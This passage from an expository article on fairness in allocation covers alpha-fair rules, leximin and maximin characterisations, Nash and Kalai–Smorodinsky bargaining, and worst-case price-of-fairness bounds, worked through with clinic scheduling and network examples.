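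Mo and Walrand brought the family to network engineering in 2000, apparently without drawing on Atkinson. They wanted a compromise between fairness to users and full use of the network. They also designed a way for users' computers to reach the chosen rates without messages from the network. Each computer adjusts its sending rate to keep a target amount of its data waiting in queues along the route. For α = 1 the target is the same at any rate. For α = 2 it is inversely proportional to the rate, so a user with half the rate keeps twice as much data waiting, which gives them a larger share. The targets become very large and unstable at low rates, so Mo and Walrand consider the method mainly of theoretical interest for α above 1.

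*Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018) lists α = 2 as the value that corresponds to the internet's TCP.

*An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation* (Lan, Kao and colleagues, 2010) starts from five axioms for a measure of fairness alone. One is that multiplying everyone's amount by the same number leaves fairness unchanged. Such a measure depends only on shares, so waste does not affect it. In the home help problem, (2, 2, 2) is perfectly fair by this measure, although 6 of the 12 hours go unused, and (2, 4, 6) is less fair. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness* (2022) calls such measures relative. By a relative measure, (1, 2) is as fair as (100, 200), although the gap is 100 times larger in the second.

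Alpha-fairness combines a measure of this kind with the total. If *T* is the total utility and *s*ᵢ is each person's share of it, the score for any α other than 1 is

*W*(*u*) = *T*^(1−α) × Σᵢ *s*ᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α).

The first factor depends only on the size of the total, and the second, which measures fairness, only on how people share it. Together they ensure that the score rises whenever someone gains and no one else loses, which the fairness factor alone doesn't ensure.

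Engineers often say that a larger α is fairer, and Lan and colleagues offer an interpretation of this claim. In the encyclopedia article *Fairness*, Lan adds that it isn't obvious what it would mean for α = 3 to be fairer than α = 2, and that the effect of α on the total can be surprising. For example, suppose a planner must choose between (5, 5, 20), which has a total of 30, and (4, 12, 12), which has a total of 28. The planner picks the first at α = 0 and the second at α = 1, 2 and 3. From α = 4 upwards the planner picks the first again, because its lowest utility is higher. Raising α from 3 to 4 therefore increases the total, but it also reduces the second-lowest utility from 12 to 5.

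Fairness scores on their own can be just as hard to interpret. Lan compares the allocations (1, 2, 3) and (1, 10, 100). Dividing the smallest amount by the largest gives 0.33 and 0.01, so the first looks 33 times as fair. Jain's index divides the square of the total by the number of people times the sum of the squared amounts. It gives 0.86 and 0.41, so the first looks only about twice as fair.

### Different ways to write the parameter

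Authors write the family in several ways, and the same number can mean opposite things.

| Where it appears | Each person's term | Utilitarian | Proportional fairness | Leximin (limit) | Same as α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and Walrand; Chen and Hooker | *u*^(1−α)/(1−α), or ln *u* | α = 0 | α = 1 | α → ∞ | α = 2 |
| Atkinson's index | *x*^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or ln *x* | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε → ∞ | ε = 2 |
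| Moulin | *u*^*p*, ln *u*, or −*u*^(−*q*) | *p* = 1 | *p* or *q* → 0 | *q* → ∞ | *q* = 1 |
| Rahmattalabi and colleagues | *u*^α/α, or ln *u* | α → 1 | α = 0 | α → −∞ | α = −1 |

Subtracting α from 1 converts between the first and last rows, so only α = ½ means the same in both. A planner who reads "α = 0" in the wrong convention will maximise the total when the author meant the product, or the other way round.

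The names of the special cases can mislead too. *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* equates the limit at infinity with the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining rule. The two rules are the same only if the planner normalises utilities or everyone's best possible utility is the same. In the clinic example, they choose different schedules.

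## Which principles single out each rule?

The principles behind the alpha family let a planner pick any α, but stronger principles leave only one rule. Economists say that a list of principles *characterises* a rule if it is the only rule that satisfies all of them. Anyone who rejects the rule must then reject at least one of the principles.

The results come from social choice theory, where the planner ranks every possible utility vector, and bargaining theory, where the planner only picks one vector from each feasible set. Most of the social choice results use two principles from Moulin's derivation: *strong Pareto* (a vector ranks higher if someone gains and nobody loses) and *anonymity* (the ranking doesn't depend on who has which utility).

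### Hammond equity

*Hammond equity*, named after the economist Peter Hammond, is the principle most closely tied to leximin. It applies when two utility vectors differ for only two people. If moving from one vector to the other makes the worse-off person gain and the better-off person lose, and the worse-off person doesn't overtake the better-off one, then the new vector must be at least as good as the old one, however much the better-off person loses. In symbols, if *v*ᵢ < *u*ᵢ ≤ *u*ⱼ < *v*ⱼ and everyone else has the same utility in both vectors, then *u* is at least as good as *v*.

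Under Hammond equity, a change must be at least as good if it helps a worse-off person at the expense of a better-off one, without reversing their order or affecting anyone else. The Pigou–Dalton principle requires this only when the gain equals the loss. If two people have 10 and 100, both principles require (11, 99) to be at least as good. Hammond equity also requires (11, 11) to be at least as good, although the better-off person gives up 89 so that the other can gain 1.

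One argument for the stronger principle is that equal transfers aren't always meaningful. *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities* (Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes, 2017) considers data such as survey answers about health or happiness, where we know only the order of the scores. A change from (1, 4) to (2, 3) looks like an equal transfer. But if we square the scores, which preserves their order, the change is from (1, 16) to (4, 9), so one person gains 3 and the other loses 7. With such data, we can say only that both people end up between their old positions.

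However, Gravel and his co-authors note that narrowing one gap can widen others. If (1, 10, 10) becomes (2, 3, 10), the second person, who was level with the third, falls 7 behind.

Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies Hammond equity, strong Pareto and anonymity. We can see how the proof works by comparing (1, 10, 10) with a vector that gives everyone at least 2:

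1. Raise the first person to 1.4 and lower the second to 1.9. By Hammond equity, (1.4, 1.9, 10) is at least as good as (1, 10, 10).
2. Raise the first person to 1.8 and lower the third to 1.9. By Hammond equity, (1.8, 1.9, 1.9) is at least as good as (1.4, 1.9, 10).
3. Any vector that gives everyone at least 2 is better than (1.8, 1.9, 1.9), because everyone has more.

The vector with the higher minimum utility therefore always ranks higher. If the lowest utilities are equal, the planner can set those people aside and repeat the argument for everyone else.

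Each step involves only two people, but together the steps settle a conflict between one person and everyone else. The same argument would work with a thousand people at 10, using more steps. Someone who finds Hammond equity reasonable for two people may therefore be surprised by what it implies for large groups.

The principle is also hard to limit to people who are very badly off. Suppose a planner gives priority to the worst-off person only if, in one of the two options, that person has less than 1 per cent of the average. The average in (4.95, 10,000) is about 5,000, so the first person's interests decide any comparison with it. The planner must then rank (5, 5.5) at least as high as (4.95, 10,000), and (4.95, 10,000) at least as high as (4.9, 6). It follows that (5, 5.5) ranks at least as high as (4.9, 6), although nobody in either is poor by the planner's standard. According to *Social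 Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2001), Bertil Tungodden proved in 1999 that a rule with limited priority of this kind must be leximin. The planner can avoid this by refusing to rank imaginary vectors such as (4.95, 10,000), but then the ranking is incomplete.

### Keeping continuity leads to maximin

Leximin isn't continuous, and no ranking can satisfy continuity, Hammond equity and strong Pareto together. *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being* (Sakamoto, 2020) shows this with the vectors (1, 2) and (1, 3). By strong Pareto, (1, 3) is better than (1, 2). By Hammond equity, (1 + *e*, 2) is better than (1, 3) for any small positive *e*, because the worse-off person gains and the better-off person loses. As *e* shrinks to zero, continuity requires (1, 2) to be at least as good as (1, 3), which contradicts strong Pareto.

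A planner who wants both continuity and Hammond equity can therefore require only *weak Pareto*, which says that a vector must rank higher if it gives everyone more. *A characterization of the maximin social ordering* (Miyagishima, 2010) shows that maximin is the only ranking that satisfies these three principles.

The three steps above still work because the last one relies only on everyone gaining, so a vector with a higher minimum is still better. Now take two vectors with the same minimum, such as (2, 5) and (2, 100). Adding a tiny amount to both entries of (2, 5) raises its minimum, so the new vector beats (2, 100). By continuity, (2, 5) itself is at least as good as (2, 100). The same argument with the vectors swapped shows the reverse, so the two tie.

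Bosmans and Ooghe (2013), in *A characterization of maximin*, derive the same rule from anonymity and a weaker equity principle, which covers only cases where one person is worst off and everyone else is equally well off. Closing the gap between that person and the rest reduces inequality without opening new gaps among the others, so the objection from (1, 10, 10) and (2, 3, 10) doesn't apply.

Maximin satisfies continuity but lets unconcerned people, whose utility is the same under either option, affect the ranking. Suppose a planner could raise one person's utility from 2 to 3 without affecting a neighbour. If the neighbour has 0, maximin ranks (2, 0) and (3, 0) equally, so it gives the planner no reason to act. If the neighbour has 5, it ranks (3, 5) above (2, 5). Leximin favours the improvement whatever the neighbour has.

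### Comparing levels only

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, show that a planner may be unable to avoid Hammond equity, even though many people will reject it after seeing the example with 10 and 100. Suppose the planner can compare only levels of utility, as in "Birch is worse off than Ash". Applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities changes none of these comparisons, so it must not change the ranking. The paper combines this requirement with strong Pareto, anonymity and *separability* (independence of unconcerned people). It also assumes, as welfarists do, that the ranking of two options depends only on the utilities in those two.

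The gap between the two people in (2, 3) lies inside the gap in (1, 10). Some increasing function turns 1, 2, 3 and 10 into 5, 40, 41 and 50, so the planner has to rank (40, 41) against (5, 50) the same way as (2, 3) against (1, 10). The same ranking applies to every pair of options in which one gap lies inside the other. By separability and anonymity, it also doesn't matter who the two people are or what anyone else has. The planner must therefore always prefer the narrow gap, always prefer the wide gap, or always call it a tie.

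A tie is impossible. If (2, 3) and (1.5, 3) both tied with (1, 10), they would tie with each other, but by strong Pareto (2, 3) is better. A planner who always prefers the narrow gap satisfies a strict form of Hammond equity, and the rule is leximin. If the planner always prefers the wide gap, the rule is *leximax*, which gives absolute priority to the best-off person. D'Aspremont and Gevers exclude leximax with an extra axiom, leaving only leximin.

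Without separability, a planner could rank allocations among three people by the median utility, breaking ties by the lowest and then the highest. This rule uses only utility levels and satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity. But, like the Gini weights, it violates separability, because it prefers (4, 4) to (1, 9) when an unaffected third person has 0 and reverses that ranking when the third person has 10.

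The theorem applies to planners who can't compare gains, such as those with only ranked survey answers. The clinic's planner can count patients, so the theorem gives that planner no reason to use leximin. D'Aspremont and Gevers also didn't treat a lower information requirement as a reason to choose leximin. In their view, leximin needs no less information in any meaningful sense once planners make comparisons between people at all.

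Knowing which gains are larger isn't enough to apply the utilitarian rule either. Suppose three people have (4, 4, 4), and a change would take 3 from the first and 2 from the second. The total falls if the third gains 4.5 and rises if the third gains 5.6. The third person's gain is larger than either loss in both cases, so a planner who can rank gains but can't add them can't tell the cases apart. In their later survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that leximin is again the only rule such a planner can use that satisfies strong Pareto, separability and two mild conditions on fairness.

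### Comparing gains only

If the planner can compare gains but not levels, the ranking has to stay the same when we add a different amount to each person's utility. Only the utilitarian rule satisfies this requirement together with strong Pareto and anonymity. D'Aspremont and Gevers adapted the proof from the mathematician John Milnor, who had used it to study decisions under uncertainty.

The vectors (60, 20) and (30, 50) both total 80. By anonymity, the planner can sort them into (20, 60) and (30, 50). Since each person's zero is arbitrary, the planner can subtract 20 from the first entry of each vector and 50 from the second, which gives (0, 10) and (10, 0). These differ only in who has what, so they tie, and so do (60, 20) and (30, 50). The same steps show that any two vectors with equal totals tie. By strong Pareto, a larger total is then better.

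The lists of principles for the utilitarian rule and for leximin are compatible, apart from the information they assume. The utilitarian rule also satisfies separability, and leximin also satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity. As in Raschka's result, the disagreement is about which comparisons the planner may use.

### Comparing levels and gains

If the planner can compare both utility levels and utility differences across people, the ranking has to stay the same only when we multiply everyone's utility by the same positive number or add the same amount to everyone's. D'Aspremont and Gevers asked at the end of their 1977 paper which rules are possible in this case, and Deschamps and Gevers answered in 1978 for three or more people. Any rule that also satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and separability must be leximin, leximax or a rule that ranks one utility vector above another whenever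 its total is larger.

The original proof was long, but Sakamoto gives a short one. Suppose one person has 0 and another has 12, and a planner judges this as good as giving them 4 each. Because the common zero and unit are arbitrary, the equivalent equal level must always be a third of the way up from the lower utility to the higher one, so a unit for the worse-off person counts as much as two units for the better-off person.

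Consider three people with 10, 20 and 30. One unit for the lowest is worth two units for the middle person, and each of those is worth two for the highest, so one unit for the lowest is worth four for the highest. But by separability, the planner can ignore the middle person and treat the other two as a pair, for whom the rate is two. The two results agree only if the rate equals its own square. A rate of 1 gives the utilitarian rule. The other possibilities are leximin and leximax, where no gain to one person can make up for a loss to the other.

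The theorem doesn't settle ties between equal totals. For example, a planner could maximise the total and use leximin to choose between (60, 20) and (40, 40). Requiring continuity as well rules out such tie-breaks, along with leximin and leximax, and leaves only the plain utilitarian rule.

Two of the assumptions are open to question. One is that adding the same amount to everyone's utility makes no difference. It does make a difference if zero means no patients treated, and dropping this assumption makes the alpha-fair rules possible again.

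The other is separability. Sakamoto replaces it with a weaker condition, under which the planner may ignore unconcerned people only if their rank is the same in both options. With strong Pareto, anonymity and the Pigou–Dalton principle, this allows leximin, weighted sums that count lower ranks at least as much as higher ones, and combinations of the two. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, for example, a unit for the lowest person is worth 1.5 units for the middle one and 3 for the highest, while a unit for the middle person is worth 2 for the highest. There is no contradiction, because the rate can now depend on rank. An example of a combination is to maximise the lowest utility first and then the total.

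D'Aspremont and Gevers regard these weighted sums as the least demanding rules that escape the standard objections to both leximin and the utilitarian rule. The objection to leximin is that it gives absolute priority to the worst-off. One objection to the utilitarian rule is that it ranks giving a prize outright to one of two identical people as equal to tossing a coin for it, though many people think the coin toss is fairer.

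### Comparing percentages

Proportional fairness requires a meaningful zero but not a common unit, so its ranking of positive utility vectors stays the same if we multiply each person's utility by a different positive number. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that ranking by the product of utilities is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with continuity, strong Pareto and anonymity.

The proof uses logarithms because multiplying a utility by a number adds a constant to its logarithm. The planner is therefore in the same position as one who can compare only gains, but with gains measured in logarithms. The rule must then maximise the sum of the logarithms, which is the same as maximising the product of the utilities.

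We can also use Milnor's steps directly, dividing instead of subtracting. The vectors (60, 20) and (30, 40) both have a product of 1,200. Sorted, they are (20, 60) and (30, 40). Dividing both first entries by 20 and both second entries by 40 gives (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 1), which tie.

Rescaling also shows why no impartial ranking is left when each person's zero is arbitrary too, as in Arrow's theorem. By anonymity, (1, 2) ties with (2, 1). Rescaling the first person's utility so that 1 stays at 1 and 2 becomes 10, and the second person's so that 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 3, turns this into a tie between (1, 3) and (10, 2). But (10, 2) also ties with (2, 10), so (1, 3) must tie with (2, 10), even though (2, 10) gives both people more.

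### Nash's four axioms

Nash did allow the two bargainers' units and zeros to be arbitrary, yet he found a rule. He could do so because he measured gains from the disagreement point. If a bargainer's zero moves, the disagreement point moves with it and the gains stay the same. He also didn't ask for a ranking of utility vectors. He asked only which deal the bargainers would reach in each convex feasible set, and assumed four things about it:

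- *Pareto optimality*: no other feasible deal is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the other.
- *Symmetry*: if the feasible set treats the bargainers identically, they gain equally.
- *Invariance*: changing either bargainer's unit or zero doesn't change the deal.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some deals become impossible but the chosen one is still possible, it is still the chosen one.

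Symmetry, Pareto optimality, independence and invariance are enough to single out the deal with the largest product of gains. In units that make this deal (1, 1), the percentage condition keeps every feasible total at or below 2, so all feasible deals lie inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). If the whole triangle were feasible, symmetry and Pareto optimality would select (1, 1). The real feasible set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so independence selects it too. Invariance then lets us go back to the original units.

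Nash's independence axiom concerns what happens to a choice when other options are removed. It differs from the welfarist principle that a ranking of two options depends only on the utilities in those two.

### When better prospects lead to a worse deal

Suppose Gil and Hana can agree on any deal in the convex set with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0), with Gil's utility first. The set is symmetric, so they choose (0.75, 0.75).

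Now suppose better deals become possible, and the corners are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). For any utility Gil might get, Hana can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. Each can still get at most 1. Along the new upper edge, Hana's utility is 1 minus 0.3 times Gil's, so the product of their utilities grows until Gil has 1 and is largest at (1, 0.7). Hana's utility has fallen from 0.75 to 0.70, even though Hana's options have improved.

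Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, keep Nash's other three axioms but replace independence with *monotonicity*. For two people, this means that if the set grows in Hana's favour while the most Gil could get stays the same, Hana must not end up with less. They prove that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. It gives each person the same fraction of the most they could get, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

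| Feasible set | Largest product | Equal fractions of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| Enlarged | (1, 0.70) | (0.77, 0.77) |

A proportionally fair planner would reply that moving from (0.77, 0.77) to (1, 0.70) gives Gil 30 per cent more and Hana only 9 per cent less, and that Gil's gain wasn't possible before. Hana may find little comfort in being told that she gets less because of the new options.

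One problem with the equal-fractions rule is that removing options it didn't choose can change its choice. Suppose the clinic's staff can mix schedules, and both this rule and the product rule choose two days in each town, which gives (60, 20). Then Ash's pharmacy becomes able to supply medicine for only 60 patients a month. The current schedule treats 60 patients in Ash, so it is still possible, and the product rule keeps it. But the most Ash could get has fallen from 120 to 60, while Birch's maximum is still 40. The equal-fractions rule now gives each town two-thirds of its maximum, which cuts Ash from 60 patients to 40 and raises Birch from 20 to about 27.

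Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, calls a rule "standard" if it satisfies symmetry, invariance and a weak form of Pareto optimality. The Nash rule is the only standard rule that satisfies independence, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only one that satisfies monotonicity, so no standard rule satisfies both. The two rules agree when the feasible set is a triangle, such as the clinic's before the limit, because rescaling makes any such triangle symmetric.

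With two people, a planner who gives up invariance can satisfy both independence and monotonicity by applying leximin to the original utilities. In the clinic, leximin gives (30, 30) with or without the pharmacy's limit. But the planner then has to decide that a patient in Ash counts the same as a patient in Birch.

### Three or more people

Giving everyone an equal fraction of their maximum utility can be wasteful when more than two people are involved. Suppose Ida and Jon must divide one hour with a physiotherapist, while Kim has an hour that nobody else can use. Each person's utility is the number of hours they get, and each could get at most 1. The largest equal fraction is a half, which leaves half of Kim's hour unused. A planner who treats Ida and Jon alike and wastes nothing would choose (½, ½, 1).

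Now suppose the three can split both hours between them as they like, though nobody can use more than one. Every earlier option is still possible, and everyone's maximum is still 1. The three people's positions are now interchangeable, so an impartial planner who wastes nothing has to choose (⅔, ⅔, ⅔). Kim loses a third of an hour even though the set has grown. So no planner can always avoid waste, treat people impartially and also ensure that nobody loses when the set grows and everyone's maximum stays the same. Cao and colleagues credit Alvin Roth with proving in 1979 that no rule for three or more people satisfies all of Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms.

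*Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) avoids this contradiction by weakening monotonicity. Under *individual monotonicity*, Kim must not lose when the set grows, provided that what Ida and Jon could get between them stays the same. In the example, Ida and Jon could share at most one hour before and can now have an hour each, so the principle doesn't apply to Kim.

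Imai combines this with Pareto optimality, symmetry, invariance and a limited form of independence, which requires that removing unchosen options not change the choice as long as everyone's maximum stays the same. This independence condition therefore doesn't cover Ash's complaint about the pharmacy. Only leximin applied to normalised utilities satisfies the whole list. With two people, it is the same as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. When the shares for Ida, Jon and Kim are separate, it gives (½, ½, 1), because the planner keeps raising Kim's share after Ida and Jon can get no more.

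So leximin has two quite different justifications. In social choice theory, it is the rule for planners who can compare people's levels of utility, and changing the unit of one person's utility can change the result. In Imai's theorem, the planner makes no such comparisons, and changing one person's unit has no effect. Cao and colleagues call the normalised version "max-min fairness".

### The rules and the principles

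The table compares the rules on the principles in this section and on which changes in how utility is measured leave their results the same. The entries for the product assume positive utilities, and those for monotonicity assume a convex feasible set in which people may take less than they could. The last two columns assume that zero stays fixed when the measurement changes. If the planner measures gains from a disagreement point that moves with the utilities, the two rules in those columns also give the same results under any change of zero. Alpha-fair rules other than the utilitarian rule and the product give the same results only under a change of unit that is the same for everyone.

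| Principle or change | Utilitarian | Maximin | Leximin | Largest product | Leximin on normalised utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better if someone gains and nobody loses | Yes | Only if everyone gains | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hammond equity | No | Yes | Yes | No | For normalised utilities |
| Continuity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Separability | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | While maximums stay the same |
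| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | While maximums stay the same |
| Monotonicity for two people | No | Depends on tie-breaking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multiply everyone's utility by the same number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiply each person's utility by a different number | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Add the same amount to everyone's utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
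| Add a different amount to each person's utility | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Apply any increasing function to everyone's utility | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

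## How much total utility can each rule cost at worst?

If the clinic's staff can mix schedules from month to month, a utilitarian planner treats 120 patients a month, all of them in Ash. A proportionally fair planner treats 80 and a leximin planner treats 60. The *price of fairness* is the share of the largest possible total utility that a planner gives up by following a fair rule:

(largest total − total under the fair rule) / largest total.

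For the clinic, the price is one-third for proportional fairness and one-half for leximin.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced this measure in *The Price of Fairness* (2011). They were motivated partly by air traffic control in the United States, where researchers had designed schedules that would greatly reduce the total cost of delays. Hardly anyone had adopted these schedules, apparently because some airlines stood to lose from them. They study how high the price of fairness can be for a given number of people when we know only that the feasible set is convex and bounded and includes its boundary.

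The worst-case loss of total utility depends on how we measure utility. If the clinic's planner normalises the two towns' utilities, every Pareto optimal schedule has a total utility of 1, so fairness doesn't reduce the total. The paper's main theorem therefore covers problems where everyone has the same maximum utility, either naturally or after normalising. In these problems, leximin gives the same result on original and normalised utilities.

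### Equal maximum utilities

For *n* people with equal maximums, Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the price of fairness is at most

- 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n* for proportional fairness, and
- 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² for leximin.

For every *n*, some feasible set reaches the leximin bound. The bound for proportional fairness is exact only when √*n* is a whole number. Cao and colleagues found the exact worst case for the remaining values of *n*.

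| People | Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | Proportional fairness, exact worst case | Leximin, exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 36.0% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 96.1% |

With two people, neither proportional fairness nor leximin can lose much of the largest possible total utility. With many people, both can lose almost all of it, but the worst-case loss grows much faster under leximin. In the worst case with *n* people, proportional fairness achieves about 2/√*n* of the largest possible total, and leximin about 4/*n*. For 10,000 people, that is 2 per cent and 0.04 per cent.

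### Why the price can't be higher

Suppose each of *n* people has a maximum utility of 1, and let *p* be the proportionally fair vector. Every feasible vector *u* satisfies Σᵢ *u*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ ≤ *n*. For two people, equality defines a line that touches the feasible set at *p*, and the whole set lies on or below it.

If we write *c*ᵢ for 1/(*np*ᵢ), the condition becomes

Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*u*ᵢ ≤ 1.

We can think of *c*ᵢ as the cost of a unit of utility for person *i*, and of the planner as having a budget of 1. No cost is more than 1, because each person could have a utility of 1 if the others had nothing, and that allocation must fit the budget.

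To get the largest total from this budget, the planner would give a utility of 1 to the person with the lowest cost, then to the person with the next lowest, and so on until the money ran out. Suppose it runs out after *x* people. The largest total is then at most *x*, and we can compare it with the proportionally fair total:

1. The costs of these *x* people add up to 1, so they average 1/*x*.
2. Person *i* has a proportionally fair utility of 1/(*nc*ᵢ). If the *x* people all have the average cost, each gets *x*/*n*, and together they get *x*²/*n*. If their costs differ, they get more.
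3. Each of the other *n* − *x* people has a cost of at most 1, so each gets at least 1/*n*.

The proportionally fair total is therefore at least (*x*² + *n* − *x*)/*n*. Dividing by *x* shows that the planner keeps at least this share of the largest total:

*x*/*n* + 1/*x* − 1/*n*.

The share is smallest when *x* = √*n*, where it equals (2√*n* − 1)/*n*.

If √*n* isn't a whole number, the budget runs out partway through serving someone. Reaching the bound would require this person's cost to be both 1/√*n*, as it is for the people the planner serves in full, and 1, as it is for the people who get nothing. Cao and colleagues show that this conflict accounts for the whole gap between the 2011 bound and the exact worst case.

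For two people, proportional fairness loses the largest share of total utility when one person needs about 73 per cent of the resource (exactly √3 − 1) to reach a utility of 1 and the other needs all of it. The utilitarian planner gives the first person 73 per cent, for utilities of 1 and 0.27. The proportionally fair planner gives each person half, for utilities of 0.68 and 0.5. The total falls from 1.27 to 1.18, a loss of 6.7 per cent.

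The argument for leximin is similar. Let *φ* be the highest utility that everyone can have at once, so that the leximin total is at least *nφ*. Because the feasible set is convex, there are weights adding up to 1 such that the weighted sum of utilities is at most *φ* throughout the set. Each weight is at most *φ*, since each person could have a utility of 1 alone. The utilitarian allocation has a weighted sum of *φ*, so the weights of the people who get nothing add up to 1 − *φ*, and there must be at least (1 − *φ*)/*φ* of them. The largest total is then at most *n* + 1 − 1/*φ*. The ratio of *nφ* to this bound is smallest when *φ* = 2/(*n* + 1), where it equals 4*n*/(*n* + 1)².

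Leximin therefore loses the most total utility when the utilitarian planner would serve about half the people. Proportional fairness loses the most when the planner would serve only about √*n* people, such as 10 out of 100.

### A network that reaches the bounds

Ordinary problems can reach these bounds. The earlier network has two links, two local users and one long-distance user. If each link has a capacity of 1, any user could have a rate of 1 if the others had nothing, so all three users have the same maximum rate.

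| Rule | Long-distance user | Each local user | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Proportional fairness | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 | 16.7% |
| Leximin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 25% |

Both prices are the exact worst case for three people.

Bertsimas and colleagues extend this network to any number of links. With *k* links, *k* local users and *k* − 1 long-distance users who cross every link, each link carries *k* users. The leximin planner gives everyone a rate of 1/*k*, while the utilitarian planner gives each local user 1 and long-distance users nothing. The price of fairness equals the leximin bound for 2*k* − 1 people. For example, with 50 links and 49 long-distance users, leximin gives all 99 users a rate of 0.02, for a total of 1.98 instead of 50. The loss is large because each unit given to a long-distance user takes up a unit of capacity on all 50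 links.

The network needs more long-distance users to reach the bound for proportional fairness. With 10 links and 90 long-distance users, each local user gets 0.1 and each long-distance user gets 0.01. The total is 1.9, compared with 10 for the utilitarian planner.

A planner who doesn't insist on following one rule exactly can avoid most of these losses. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that the average of the utilitarian, proportionally fair and leximin allocations comes within a factor of three of the best possible result by each rule's own standard. In the network with 50 links, using each allocation a third of the time gives a total of about 26, and the long-distance users get about half their leximin rate. But such an average may not be Pareto optimal, and it doesn't inherit the principles that single out the rules it combines.

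### When one person could gain far more than the others

The price of proportional fairness for the clinic is one-third, far above the 6.7 per cent in the table, although there are only two towns. It can be this high because the towns' maximums are unequal, at 120 patients for Ash and 40 for Birch.

Cao and colleagues give the exact worst case for any list of maximums. They apply leximin to normalised utilities, as Bertsimas and colleagues do, and add up the original utilities. For two people, if the larger maximum *L* is at least twice the smaller maximum *S*, the largest share of the maximum total utility that either rule can lose is ½(1 − *S*/*L*). For maximums of 120 and 40, this is one-third. The clinic is therefore a worst case, since neither rule could lose a larger share in any convex problem with those two maximums.

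If the road gets so bad that the staff can treat only one patient a day in Birch, both rules still give each town two days, so the staff treat 60 patients in Ash and 2 in Birch. The total is 62 instead of 120, a loss of 48 per cent. As Birch's maximum shrinks towards zero, the loss rises towards 50 per cent.

For *n* people, the price of fairness can rise towards 1 − 1/*n* when one person's maximum utility is far larger than everyone else's. The utilitarian planner then gives that person nearly everything. A fair planner may give them only 1/*n* of their maximum, and the others' gains are too small to make up the difference. In Cao and colleagues' example with nine people, the worst case under equal maximums is 44 per cent for proportional fairness and 64 per cent for leximin. Both rise towards 89 per cent as one person's maximum grows far larger than the rest.

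Proportional fairness and leximin on normalised utilities each lose at most 1 − 1/*n* of the maximum total utility, because both give everyone at least 1/*n* of their own maximum. For proportional fairness, this is the guarantee that fair-division researchers call proportionality. For leximin, it holds because averaging the *n* allocations that each give one person their maximum leaves everyone with at least 1/*n* of theirs, and this average is feasible because the set of allocations is convex. The fair total is therefore at least 1/*n* of the sum of everyone's maximums, and no allocation has a total above that sum.

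Leximin on the original utilities has no such limit. With the bad road, a planner who equalises the number of patients spends almost the whole month in Birch and treats about 3.9 patients in each town. The total is 7.7 instead of 120, a loss of 94 per cent even with only two towns.

### Other values of alpha

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extend the result to every alpha-fair rule. We can see where their formula comes from by using the line network again, this time with *x* links, *x* local users and *n* − *x* long-distance users. One more unit for a long-distance user takes one unit from each of the *x* local users, so an alpha-fair planner gives a local user *x*^(1/α) times the rate of a long-distance user. The planner then keeps this share of the largest total:

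(*x*^(1+1/α) + *n* − *x*) / (*x*^(1+1/α) + *x*(*n* − *x*)).

When the maximums are equal, the price of fairness is at most 1 minus the smallest value of this expression for *x* from 1 to *n*. Setting α to 1 gives the 2011 bound for proportional fairness, and letting α go to infinity gives the one for leximin. For large *n*, the share of the maximum total utility that remains in the worst case shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−α/(α+1)).

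A network can have only a whole number of links, so its price may fall slightly short of the bound. The paper gives a method for building bad cases for any α and *n*. In the paper's test cases, the price was 0.5 percentage points below the bound on average and 2.3 points below at most.

The paper also measures the opposite loss, which it calls the *price of efficiency*. This is the share of the highest possible minimum utility that the worst-off person loses when the planner uses an alpha-fair rule instead of leximin. Suppose four people share one unit of a resource. Three of them need only a quarter of it to reach their maximum utility of 1, and the fourth needs all of it. A proportionally fair planner gives everyone a quarter, for utilities of (1, 1, 1, ¼). A leximin planner gives everyone a utility of 4/7, or about 0.57. The fourth person gets 56 per cent less utility under proportional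 fairness than under leximin, which is the worst case for four people.

In the same example, proportional fairness achieves the utilitarian total of 3.25, while leximin achieves 2.29, a loss of 30 per cent.

The two formulas give these worst cases for four people:

| α | Largest possible loss of total utility | Largest possible loss for the worst-off person |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 18% | 83% |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 25% | 56% |
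| 2 | 30% | 32% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| Leximin | 36% | 0 |

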